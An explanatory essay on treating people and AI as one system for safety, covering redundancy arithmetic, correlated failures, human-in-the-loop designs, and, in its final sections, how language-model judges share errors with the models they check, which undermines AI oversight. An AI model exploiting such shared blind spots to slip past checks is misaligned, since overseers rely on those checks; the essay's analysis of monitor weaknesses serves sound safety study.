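# Redundancy and human oversight in AI systems: treating people and machines as one system

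## What it means to treat people and AI as one system

Human oversight of AI is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the risks of its use. Organisations that rely on it usually accept that the AI will make mistakes, and they expect a person or a second machine to catch them. Engineers call this redundancy, which means that more than one component can do a task or catch an error, so one failure does not necessarily make the whole system fail. Whether redundancy still works when one component is an AI and another is a person depends on several conditions, and on what counts as the system.

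Medical imaging is a simple example. A hospital uses software to mark areas of its scans that look suspicious. A radiologist then reads the scan along with any marks and decides whether to call the patient back. The vendor can publish an error rate for the software, and the hospital can calculate another for radiologists who read scans without it. But the patient is affected by the decision the radiologist makes with the software, and neither figure measures how often that decision is wrong.

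These rates can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people have a scan and 100 of them have a tumour. The software marks 90 of the tumours and 90 of the 900 healthy scans. The radiologist confirms 85 of the marked tumours, dismisses the other 5 as harmless, and finds 4 of the 10 the software missed. On the healthy scans, the radiologist dismisses 70 of the 90 marks but calls back 7 people whose scans had no mark.

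| | Misses (of 100 tumours) | False alarms (of 900 healthy scans) |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 10 | 90 |
| Software and radiologist | 11 | 27 |

A miss is a real problem that goes undetected, and a false alarm is a warning when there is no problem. In this example, involving the radiologist cuts false alarms by more than two thirds but makes misses slightly more common. Nobody could have predicted either result from the software's own figures.

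The combined system here is the software, the radiologist and the procedures that link them, such as who looks first and whether the radiologist must respond to every mark. Treating them as one system means analysing them together, with a single failure rate of 38 wrong decisions in 1,000. An analyst can then split that rate into misses and false alarms, because the two do different harm.

### Components, failures and boundaries

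Engineering definitions of a system can already include people. NASA defines a system as the combination of elements that together produce a needed capability, and these elements include personnel, processes and procedures as well as hardware and software. A component is any one of these elements.

The usual vocabulary for failure comes from computer science. *Dependability and its Threats* (Avizienis, Laprie and Randell) defines a system's service as its behaviour as its users perceive it, and a failure as an event in which that service departs from correct service. A system can fail because it does not meet its specification, or because the specification did not properly describe what the system was for. Software that marks every lump above a certain size, as specified, still fails a patient whose tumour is smaller. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* (Krishnan, 2003) defines reliability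 as the probability that a system survives throughout a stated period. For work that arrives case by case, as scans do, the natural counterpart is the share of cases that end without a failure.

Avizienis and colleagues also define a system's user as another system that interacts with it. The radiologist is therefore a user if the system is the software, but a component if the system is the whole reading service, whose user is the patient. The analyst has to choose where to draw the system's boundary. Baxter (2011), in *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, advises analysts to base this choice on the system's purpose and the focus of the analysis, and to state the boundary they chose.

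In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby, who work on the safety of critical systems such as flight control, write that drawing a system's boundary around just the equipment or just the algorithm is one cause of failure in complex systems. They argue that safety is a property of a mechanism in its environment, because the hazards are all in the environment. The US Federal Aviation Administration accordingly certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only in its role in a particular aircraft. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has been caused by a failure to verify that an implementation met its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to requirements that did not cover the hazards.

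*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) uses the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. The aircraft carried software that could push the nose down, and its developers had not dealt with the chance that a single faulty sensor would trigger it. The pilots could not make up for this. The paper notes that neither pilots nor airlines knew the software existed, and that the manufacturer had insisted that pilots moving from earlier models needed no new training. The system that failed included the sensor, the software, the training and the crew.

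Drawing the system boundary widely also lets engineers add safeguards around a component. Bloomfield and Rushby write that when engineers can give only weak assurance for one component, the design must generally include another that compensates, such as a "guard" that checks the first component's behaviour as it runs. This approach suits AI because nobody can fully verify a learned model. Yet none of the corporate or national AI safety frameworks that Bloomfield and Rushby examined mentioned such designs. The frameworks relied on testing and adjusting the model.

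### In the loop and on the loop

Combined systems differ in what happens when the person does nothing. A system has a human in the loop if it cannot act on a case until a person decides or approves, and a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. A hospital that requires a radiologist's signature before any letter goes to a patient has a human in the loop. If the software sent the letters while a radiologist watched a screen with a stop button, the human would be on the loop. If the radiologist were absent, the letters would wait in the first case but still go out in the second.

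These labels give little indication of how much the person can change. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) offer a finer scale. They model the AI as a program that can pause to query a person, and they call a query real only if different answers can lead to different outputs. In "trivial monitoring" there are no real queries, and the person can only stop the program, which does not count as one. In "endpoint action" there is exactly one real query, at the end, and the answer is the output. In "involved interaction" there is more than one, with no limit fixed in advance.

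Chiodo and colleagues illustrate this with a route planner. A driver might accept or ignore a single route, choose from several, or answer questions about the trip while the program works, which might lead it to recommend the train instead. They expect involved interaction, as in the last case, to be the safest, because a person who enters the process repeatedly has more chances to notice a fault. They accept that it also makes the process less predictable. But their argument is based on the structure of the computation and does not establish that people use those chances. A rule requiring human approval can also formally put a person in the loop while letting them say only yes or no.

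### Where the idea came from

The idea of analysing people and machines together comes largely from industrial control rooms. Baxter dates the first proposals for "cognitive systems engineering" to the 1970s, when computers were making plants more complex and poor use of new technology was causing failures, including the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Existing models did not help much because they tended to treat the operator as a fairly simple information processor.

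The safety researchers Erik Hollnagel and David Woods set out the field in full in a 1983 paper, reprinted as Hollnagel and Woods (1999), *Cognitive systems engineering*. They described a human-machine system as a cognitive system instead of taking it apart like a mechanism. By a cognitive system they meant an adaptive system that uses knowledge about itself and its environment to plan and modify what it does. People obviously fit this description, and machines might. Flach (2017), *Engineering ‘Cognitive Systems’*, quotes their statement that a human-machine system "regarded as a whole is definitely a cognitive system".

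This led to the "joint cognitive system", the field's basic unit of analysis. Hollnagel defines it as two or more systems considered together, at least one of which is a cognitive system. The machine need not be intelligent. A person using a tool qualifies, and so does an organisation. A joint system is identified by the job it does, whatever its parts. The idea that people and their technology form a functional unit is older, as *Design of joint systems* acknowledges, but cognitive systems engineering made it the starting point for design and evaluation.

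Woods (1985) soon applied this idea to AI in *Cognitive Technologies*. He imagined an expert program, of the kind developers were then building, that asks the user for data and returns a solution. Its developers would treat the program as the whole system and judge it by whether its solutions were usually correct. The user would end up gathering data for the program and filtering out its bad answers, though no one had planned this. Woods proposed defining the system as the human and machine together, and aiming for better performance than either could achieve alone.

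Woods doubted that the imagined consultant would reach that standard. The user was responsible for the outcome but could only accept or reject the machine's answer. Woods expected this to push people towards rejecting everything or, where the consequences of a mistaken override were too serious for them, towards never overriding. Very little was known about how well people tell a machine's correct answers from its wrong ones, and that skill might also fade once the machine did most of the work. He concluded that the joint system might perform worse than the machine by itself.

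Forty years later, Woods worked with Dane Morey and Mike Rayo on an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the study. Participants judged ten patient cases in a remote-monitoring scenario and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Depending on the condition, they had no AI help, a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, AI annotations of the relevant data, or both. Accurate predictions improved performance by 50 to 60 percent, but when the prediction was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100 percent. Most participants were students working through a simulation, so the size of the effect may not carry over to hospital wards. Still, the experiment shows that testing the algorithm alone is not enough, because such a test counts how often the algorithm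 is wrong but does not measure how its errors affect the people using it. Morey, Rayo and Woods therefore want developers to test people and AI together, with the AI performing well, moderately and badly.

Treating people and machines as one system also differs from improving the interface between them. For Hollnagel, cognitive systems engineering differs from the study of human-computer interaction because it puts the performance of the whole ahead of the interaction between the parts. People in the field also cared about interfaces. The control engineer Jens Rasmussen wanted computers to present their results in a form that suited the way operators make decisions, and the cognitive scientist Don Norman, who coined the term "cognitive engineering", wanted machines that were pleasant to use. Flach still counts both, along with Hollnagel and Woods, among those who set the field the task of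 making the cognitive system a basic unit of analysis. He criticizes designers who break the larger system into components and allow for the "human factor" as one of them. A better interface can help a joint system, but it does not guarantee that the whole performs well. In the nursing experiment, annotations meant to explain the patient's condition hardly moved participants' ratings, while the predicted percentage, shown as a solid red bar, outweighed everything else on the screen.

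Researchers still use the joint-system view. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) applies it to cars that a driver and an AI steer together and to airliners with a single pilot and an AI co-pilot. *Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction* (2026) also treats the human-AI team as one unit of analysis, and reserves the final decision for the human.

The reliability of a combination of people and machines may not be calculable from the reliability of its parts. Hollnagel and Dekker object to the long tradition of describing workers as if they were machine components, and rather unreliable ones. They argue that one part can generally be swapped for another without side effects only when the parts do not interact, and people and machines at work do interact. They add that human variability, which designers try to suppress, fills the gaps between a design and the conditions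 it meets. This is a good reason not to treat a radiologist's error rate as a fixed property, like the failure rate of a valve, since the same radiologist may read images differently with the software switched on. The objection applies less to counting the outcomes of the combination, which requires no theory of what people are like. Calculations based on components are still useful for showing what would have to be true for a combination to be safe.

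### The argument in five premises

The case for relying on combined systems, put as an argument, runs as follows.

1. A second check catches some of the failures of the first.
2. The checks do not mostly fail together.
3. A person who checks a machine still judges independently.
4. That person has the knowledge, time and power to correct an error.
5. People can measure the reliability of the combination and maintain it.

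If all five premises hold, fallible parts can form a trustworthy whole. "Trustworthy" here means what Avizienis and colleagues mean by "dependable", able to deliver service that one can justifiably trust. The conclusion does not require synergy, in which a person and an AI together do better than the better of the two alone. A combination can be safe enough for its purpose without synergy, and synergy does not guarantee that it is. If the second check is another machine, only the first, second and fifth premises apply.

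The scan example satisfies the first premise because the radiologist found 4 of the 10 tumours that the software had left unmarked. Now suppose that the same radiologist misses 15 of every 100 tumours when reading without software. Two components fail independently when one's failure on a case does not change the chance that the other fails on it. If the radiologist and the software failed independently, the radiologist would be expected to miss one or two of those 10 tumours, but the radiologist missed 6.

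One explanation is that the tumours were faint, which made them hard for both the software and the radiologist to detect. That would be a shared failure, in which several components fail on the same case or from the same cause, and it would count against the second premise. The engineering remedy is diversity, which means building or choosing components that tend to fail on different cases. Another explanation is that the absence of a mark reassured the radiologist, who then looked less carefully. This would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of examining the case oneself, and it would count against the third premise. The count of six fits both explanations. To tell them apart, the hospital would need to have the same scans read with and without the software. Researchers in breast screening have made comparisons of this kind.

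The fourth premise covers what happens after the person notices something. A radiologist with forty scans left in the session, or one who must justify every disagreement with the software to a manager, may see an error and let it stand. The employer controls much of this, which is why the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued in a 2018 note that people and AI in high-risk work should together function as a high-reliability organisation, one that runs hazardous technology with very few serious accidents.

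As for the fifth premise, the hospital in the example could fill in the table only because the numbers were invented. A real hospital learns of a missed tumour months later, if the patient comes back. By then the vendor may have updated the software, or the radiologist may have grown used to it, so the figures may describe a combination of radiologist and software that has since changed.

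## How redundancy lowers the chance of failure

The idea that a second check catches some of the failures of the first has a mathematical basis from the early days of computing. John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, presented in lectures in 1952 and published in 1956, showed how a machine can be more reliable than its parts. According to *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of redundancy in aviation, von Neumann was working out how to build a working computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes.

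### Reliable wholes from unreliable parts

Von Neumann assumed that each component gives a wrong output with some small probability, regardless of what happens in the rest of the machine. In a long chain of such components, the errors accumulate until the final output has almost nothing to do with the input. To prevent this, he proposed sending the same data to three identical machines and accepting the answer that at least two of them give.

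Suppose three machines vote on a question with two possible answers, and each is wrong independently with probability p. All three are wrong with probability p³. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), because any one of the three could be right. The majority is therefore wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. If each machine is wrong 10 percent of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. Voting gives no benefit when p is 50 percent, and it makes a wrong answer more likely when p is higher. If each machine is wrong 60 percent of the time, the majority is wrong about 65 percent of the time.

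The component that counts the votes can also fail. If it reports the wrong result with probability e, the chance of a wrong output becomes e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³). With p still at 10 percent, a counter that errs 1 percent of the time raises the chance of a wrong output from 2.8 to 3.7 percent. One that errs 8 percent of the time raises it to 10.4 percent, which is slightly worse than using a single machine. Von Neumann showed that repeated voting cannot keep errors under control unless the counter errs less than one time in six. Even then, the output cannot be more reliable than the last component it passes through.

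He got round this limit with multiplexing, his term for replacing each wire with a large bundle. The bundle counts as on if nearly all its wires are on, and as off if nearly all are off, so a few stray wires do no harm. Between stages, voting components correct most of the stray wires. If the components err rarely enough, a designer can make system failure as rare as desired by using larger bundles. But the proof requires errors to fall at random among the wires. Von Neumann assumed independent errors because they were simpler to analyse, though he wrote that dependent ones were "a good deal more realistic".

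### Ways to arrange redundant components

Majority voting is one of several common arrangements. The formulas for the others also assume independence.

In a parallel arrangement, two checks examine every case and either can catch a problem. If one misses a share p1 of problems and the other a share p2, the share missed by both is p1 × p2. In Downer's example, two components each have a one in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, so the chance that both fail is one in 100 million. Engineers could not establish such a low rate by laboratory testing, so they came to use multiplication to demonstrate reliability as well as to design for it.

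A standby component stays idle until the working one fails, like a backup generator. A switch has to detect the failure and bring in the standby. If the working component, the standby and the switch fail independently with probabilities p1, p2 and s, the whole arrangement fails with probability p1 × (s + p2 − s × p2). The standby can also break without anyone noticing. Downer recounts that in 1995 the US Federal Aviation Administration criticised the Boeing 737's rudder control because a reserve part did so little work that it could fail unnoticed. Brooker (2019), an engineer who works on replicated computer systems, adds that a redundant system must be able to run with a part missing and later return to full redundancy. A human on the loop is a standby. One NASA engineer described the astronaut in the Apollo capsule as a "redundant component" who could take over from automatic control.

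Some checkers can only block an action. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing, but cannot order one to go ahead, according to *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011). The guard that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend for components with weak assurance can work this way too. If the component doing the task is wrong with probability d, and the checker lets a wrong action pass with probability m, wrong actions go ahead with probability d × m. Such checkers suit tasks where stopping is safe, such as landing a plane, because a pilot who aborts can usually circle and try again. They are less suited to surgery, because a surgeon cannot always stop halfway through an operation.

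Layered defences put several different safeguards between a hazard and the harm it could do. In the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, each safeguard is a slice with holes, and a hazard gets through only where the holes line up.

| Arrangement | When it fails | Chance of failure | If every part fails 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parallel checks | Both miss the problem | p1 × p2 | 1% |
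| Two-out-of-three vote, with a perfect counter | At least two are wrong | 3p² − 2p³ | 2.8% |
| Standby | The working part fails, and so does the switch or the backup | p1 × (s + p2 − s × p2) | 1.9% |
| Doer and blocking checker | The doer is wrong and the checker lets it pass | d × m | 1% |
| Three layers | All three miss the problem | p1 × p2 × p3 | 0.1% |

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities works only if any one layer is enough to prevent the harm. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that a nuclear site must detect, delay and defeat attackers, and that even the best guards cannot help if nobody detects the attack. Every step has to work. If three such steps each succeed 90 percent of the time, independently of one another, all three succeed together only 73 percent of the time. The same applies when an AI gives a warning and a person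 has to respond to it, because both steps must work.

### An AI as a redundant layer

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, applies the parallel formula to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. The paper responds to LabSafety Bench, a test of how well AI models recognise dangers in scientific laboratories. According to Radpour, the test's developers concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy because they did not exceed 70 percent accuracy at identifying hazards. Radpour objects that this treats the AI as if it worked alone. People in laboratories also overlook hazards, especially when they are tired or concentrating on something else. Radpour argues that developers should ask how much safer the laboratory becomes when an AI checks for hazards alongside people.

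Suppose a person misses 20 of every 100 hazards and an AI misses 40. If their misses are independent, the AI will catch 60 percent of the 20 hazards the person missed, or 12, leaving 8 that both miss. Adding an AI that is much worse than the person has more than halved the number of missed hazards. Radpour gives three such cases, and the last column below adds the result if the person acted on only half of the AI's correct warnings about hazards the person had missed.

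| Case | Person misses | AI misses | Both miss | Missed if the person acts on half the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person, weak AI | 20% | 40% | 8% | 14% |
| Ordinary person, average AI | 20% | 30% | 6% | 13% |
| Tired person on a night shift | 50% | 30% | 15% | 32.5% |

Radpour calculated the joint figures from assumed error rates. The figures assume that the AI's errors are independent of the person's. If the AI missed the same 20 hazards as the person, the joint rate would stay at 20 percent. The figures also assume that the person acts on every correct warning and stays as careful as before the AI was introduced. Radpour acknowledges that the gain depends on people's willingness to act on the AI's prompts, and wants benchmarks to measure this willingness and the overlap between human and AI errors.

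The night shift has the largest projected gain, with the share of missed hazards falling from 50 to 15 percent, but that gain depends on a worker who is too tired to notice half the hazards responding to every warning. Radpour's calculation is still a good argument against rejecting an AI solely because its accuracy is below some threshold. An AI that recognises only 60 percent of hazards can add protection if it finds some that people miss and they act on its warnings.

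### The cost in false alarms

Those calculations count only misses. When either of two checks can raise an alarm, their false alarms add up, with cases that both wrongly flag counted once. Two independent checks that each miss 10 percent of problems and wrongly flag 10 percent of harmless cases will together miss 1 percent of problems but flag 19 percent of harmless cases. If both must agree before anyone acts, false alarms fall to 1 percent and misses rise to 19 percent. A two-out-of-three vote brings both down to 2.8 percent but requires a third such check.

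Requiring agreement makes sense when acting wrongly is more dangerous than failing to act. Bunn's example is the two-man rule for nuclear weapons, under which nobody may be alone with them. By contrast, Radpour argues that missing a laboratory hazard can be a catastrophe, whereas a false positive is "an operational friction".

The amount of friction depends on how rare the hazards are. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 procedures, of which 10 are hazardous, and the person wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones and the AI 10 percent. The person alone would catch 8 of the 10 hazards and raise about 50 false alarms. With Radpour's weak AI added, the two would catch about 9 hazards and raise about 144 false alarms. The extra false alarms may be worth accepting if each hazard is a possible explosion. But people who receive so many false warnings may start to ignore some warnings, and the 8 percent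 figure holds only if they act on every correct one.

Early police use of facial recognition in Wales also produced many false alarms. South Wales Police used cameras at public events to compare faces with a list of wanted people. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, cites the force's figures for 15 deployments, which produced 234 true matches and 2,451 false alarms. False alarms therefore made up 91.3 percent of all alerts, although this does not mean that the system wrongly flagged 91.3 percent of the people it scanned. Dietterich explains that to find every wanted person, police must set a low threshold for a match, which produces more false alarms. Crowds also contain very few wanted people, so even a small error rate among everyone else can produce more false alarms than true matches.

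Officers provided a second check, because an alert did not lead automatically to an arrest. The force said in a statement carried by Statewatch (2018) that it had arrested nobody after a false alert. But Bro Radio, a local station, reports that in the first few years hundreds of alerts led police to send an officer to someone the system had misidentified. It reports no such mistakes in the most recent five years. Williams (2025), in *How effective has facial recognition been in south Wales?*, counts 93 arrests from more than 150 deployments since 2017.

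A recent trial in Western Australia produced far fewer false alarms. Police scanned 1,380,882 faces over five months and counted nine incorrect alerts, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. They gave the error rate as 0.00065 percent, which is nine divided by the number of scans, but Civil Liberties Australia disputes how they calculated it. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) puts the total number of alerts at 292, so about 3 percent of alerts were wrong, compared with 91.3 percent in South Wales. Neither figure includes misses, the wanted people who walked past a camera without causing an alert, so they cannot show whether the Australian system was better overall or just had a stricter threshold.

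Dietterich thinks a police force could probably manage many false alarms if people checked every alert and looked for patterns in the errors. He contrasts this with facial recognition in officers' body cameras. An officer facing someone who may be armed cannot stop to check whether a match is correct, so the officer does not provide a real second check.

### Whether extra safeguards can make a system less safe

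The sociologist Charles Perrow raised a more general objection to redundancy in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He was writing about systems whose parts interact in ways that nobody planned, and in which trouble spreads quickly. Adding a safeguard to such a system adds another part that can fail and can affect the other parts in unplanned ways. Dulac and colleagues describe a case at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and the core partly melted.

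Downer uses a hypothetical aircraft to show that adding redundant parts can increase risk even when the parts fail independently. The aircraft can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. A single-engine version would be lost on 10 percent of flights. With two engines the risk falls to 2.8 percent, but with four it rises to 3.9 percent. The extra engines almost eliminate the chance of losing all power, but each one adds a chance of an explosion. Boeing made a similar argument for giving its 777 two engines, using very different probabilities. False alarms in medical screening are like exploding engines because they can do harm of their own, such as by leading to an unnecessary biopsy.

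Dulac, Marais and Leveson, replying as engineers, accept that redundancy adds complexity and encourages risk-taking, but they reject Perrow's conclusion that society should not build systems in which such accidents would be catastrophic. They argue that he wrongly treated redundancy as the only way to engineer safety. Engineers can also remove a hazard, replace a dangerous material or separate parts so that problems cannot spread, and these methods often make a system simpler.

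This reply defends safety engineering more than redundancy, which Dulac and colleagues rank among the least effective and most costly approaches. They consider it useful in fairly simple systems with loosely connected parts, where the danger is random component failure. It does not help when every component works as specified but the combination is unsafe. The Mars Polar Lander crashed because its software treated a spurious signal from the landing legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines, although the legs and the software both worked as designed. Reading medical scans is closer to the systems where redundancy helps, since each decision concerns one patient and a mistake does not spread to the next. A group of AI agents that act on one another's output is much further from those systems.

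People can also behave differently because they know about the redundancy. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) examined proposals to put more guards at US nuclear facilities after the September 11, 2001 attacks. He warned that each additional guard might be an insider working for the attackers. Guards might also do less because they expected colleagues to make up for it, which he called social shirking. And people at a site might take more risks because they felt safer.

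In *With safety and security, more can be less*, the cognitive scientist Don Norman (2004) suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people took part in reviews, but none caught switches that had apparently been installed upside down. Norman offers no evidence that the reviewers relied on one another, and the fault may simply have been hard to see. The case of the space shuttle Challenger better supports the effect on risk-taking. NASA knew that the O-rings, seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, were a problem. Downer writes that managers remained confident because each O-ring had a backup, and he attributes the decision to launch partly to that confidence. When the primary O-ring failed, it caused the backup to fail too.

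Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, replied that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. He accepted that redundant parts sometimes fail together, but argued that analysts can usually account for this by modelling the sequence of events. Another risk analyst, George Apostolakis, doubted that guards were redundant components, because one guard may not be able to do the whole job. The same doubt applies to Radpour's calculation, in which the AI can detect a hazard but the person still has to deal with it.

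Bunn agreed with Sagan that planners should account for guards' effects on one another, but showed how much the result depends on the assumed strength of those effects. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If guards otherwise fail independently, two are 84 percent effective as a force, four are 76 percent effective and six are useless. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each new guard reduced the others' effectiveness by 15 percent of its current level. The force then became more effective than it ever was in Sagan's version, and it never collapsed. With a reduction of 5 percent, its effectiveness rose to almost 100 percent and stayed there as the force grew well beyond six. Bunn also described ways that additional guards can make the others more effective. Guards who expect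 to win are more likely to stand and fight, and a larger force has enough people to apply the two-man rule.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's mechanisms in a computer simulation. Infiltration by insiders made security fall as the force grew. Shirking wasted effort and worsened the harm from insiders. Extra risk-taking did not by itself reverse the gains from a larger force, but it left the site more exposed to insiders. The simulation's mechanisms came mostly from Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows how they could affect security but not how strong they are at real sites.

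Bunn wrote that no public data existed on the strength of these effects, and proposed measuring them in the mock attacks that US nuclear facilities already carried out. But guards know when a mock attack is taking place, so they are less likely to shirk during one than on an ordinary night.

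## Why checks that fail together add little protection

The second premise in the case for combined systems is that the checks do not mostly fail together. Engineers call shared failures common-cause or common-mode failures. A second radiologist who misses exactly the same tumours as the first adds no protection, even if both miss very few.

### How overlap changes the arithmetic

Suppose one check misses a share p1 of problems and another misses a share p2. If they fail independently, both miss p1 × p2. If they do not, the calculation needs a further term, the covariance of their failures, which measures how much more often they fail together than independence predicts. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the covariance in terms of the correlation ρ between the two sets of errors:

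Share missed by both = p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

The correlation between the checks' failures is zero if the checks fail independently, positive if they tend to fail on the same cases, and negative if they tend to fail on different ones.

In Radpour's first laboratory case, a person misses 20 percent of hazards and an AI misses 40 percent. If their misses were independent, 8 percent of hazards would get past both. At a correlation of 0.3, this rises to about 13.9 percent, and the AI catches only about 6 of every 20 hazards the person missed, compared with 12 under independence. In the worst case, the AI misses every hazard the person misses, so 20 percent get past both. The correlation is then about 0.61, and it can't go higher because the AI also misses hazards that the person catches.

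The same correlation increases joint failures by a much larger factor when failures are rare. If two checks each miss 1 percent of problems and fail independently, 0.01 percent of problems get past both. With a correlation of 0.3, about 0.31 percent do, which is 31 times as many. Engineers most want to multiply miss rates when showing that a very reliable system almost never fails, but this is also where multiplying them is least trustworthy.

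Reliability engineers often estimate the effect of shared failures with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fixed fraction of each component's failures, called beta, comes from causes that disable all the components at once, such as a flood or a faulty batch of parts, and that the remaining failures are independent. Suppose two components each fail 1 percent of the time and beta is one tenth. Shared causes then disable both components 0.1 percent of the time. Independent failures coincide another 0.9% × 0.9% of the time, or about 0.008 percent. Both components therefore fail together about 0.108 percent of the time, more than ten times the 0.01 percent expected if all their failures were independent.

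Adding a third channel of the same kind barely helps, because the shared causes still disable all three 0.1 percent of the time. Engineers can do better by reducing beta, for example by giving each channel its own power supply. But the model depends on beta, which is hard to estimate because shared failures of reliable equipment are so rare.

### Programs written by separate teams

Running the same program on three computers protects against a broken chip but not against a mistake in the program. The computer scientists Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis therefore proposed N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program to the same specification and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. Avizienis suggested that developers might gain reliability for less money by combining versions that had not gone through the usual verification.

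*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

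The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round their numbers. More than one programmer had checked for only one of the two angles that three points can form when they lie on a straight line.

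Knight and Leveson expected critics to say that the students were unrepresentative and the programs too small. They replied that many of the students had already worked as programmers, and that the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions. On program size, they pointed out that designers would probably duplicate only small, critical parts of a large system. They concluded that N-version programming might still work, but that it could be less reliable than predicted by assuming versions fail independently. They advised against relying on it where lives were at stake until more evidence was available.

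The dispute then moved to whether several versions that are not fully independent are still worth their cost. The software researcher Les Hatton argued that they can be, and that a developer who can afford several may do better with them than with one. His critics replied that his calculation assumed voting's advantage keeps growing as the individual versions improve, and that data from other experiments cast doubt on this.

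AI has made extra versions of a program much cheaper to write. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. The agents used models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages, and 48 of their programs passed the entry tests. In a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

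Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, more than half of the single-program average comes from one program that failed 10,469 times. Voting protects well against one bad program because the other two outvote it, but it cannot correct a mistake that two of the three share. The worst groups still failed on 419 cases.

### Why separate teams fail on the same cases

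Programmers who never communicate can still write programs that fail together if some cases are harder than others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are hard, and any programmer's code fails on half of the hard cases and none of the easy ones. Each program then fails on 5 percent of all cases, and multiplying the rates for two programs gives an expected 2.5 joint failures. But even if the two programs fail independently on the hard cases, the chance that both fail on any one of them is one in four, so the expected number is 25.

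Eckhardt and Lee showed in the 1980s that if separate teams write two programs using the same kind of development process, the expected share of cases on which both fail is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance in difficulty between cases. Because variance cannot be negative, the programs are expected to fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, and exactly as often only if every case is equally hard. An ambiguous specification has the same effect as a hard case, since several teams may misread it in the same way.

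Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to teams that use different methods, where cases that are hard for one method may be easy for another. If this pattern is strong enough, the covariance between the two methods' difficulties is negative, and the pair fails together less often than it would if failures were independent. A person and an AI might be such a pair, but two similar language models are less likely to be.

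### Shared errors among language models

Several studies have measured how often language models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and a set of job applications. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same developer shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers and had different designs.

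These percentages do not measure how often both models are wrong, so they cannot go into the formula for joint misses. They matter because a second model used as a checker can reveal an error even when its own answer is wrong, as long as the two answers differ. If both models give the same wrong answer, nobody gets a warning. Some of the overlap may also come from errors in the answer key. When the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are counted as sharing a mistake, and such questions would make up a larger share of an accurate model's apparent errors.

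Developers often use one language model to grade another, and shared mistakes distort the grades. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade the answers of 39 others. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' actual accuracy. Using a judge from a different company does not avoid this bias if the two models make similar mistakes.

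Goel and colleagues compared 130 models from different developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. If the trend continues, AI checkers will become less independent of the models they check as people come to rely on them more.

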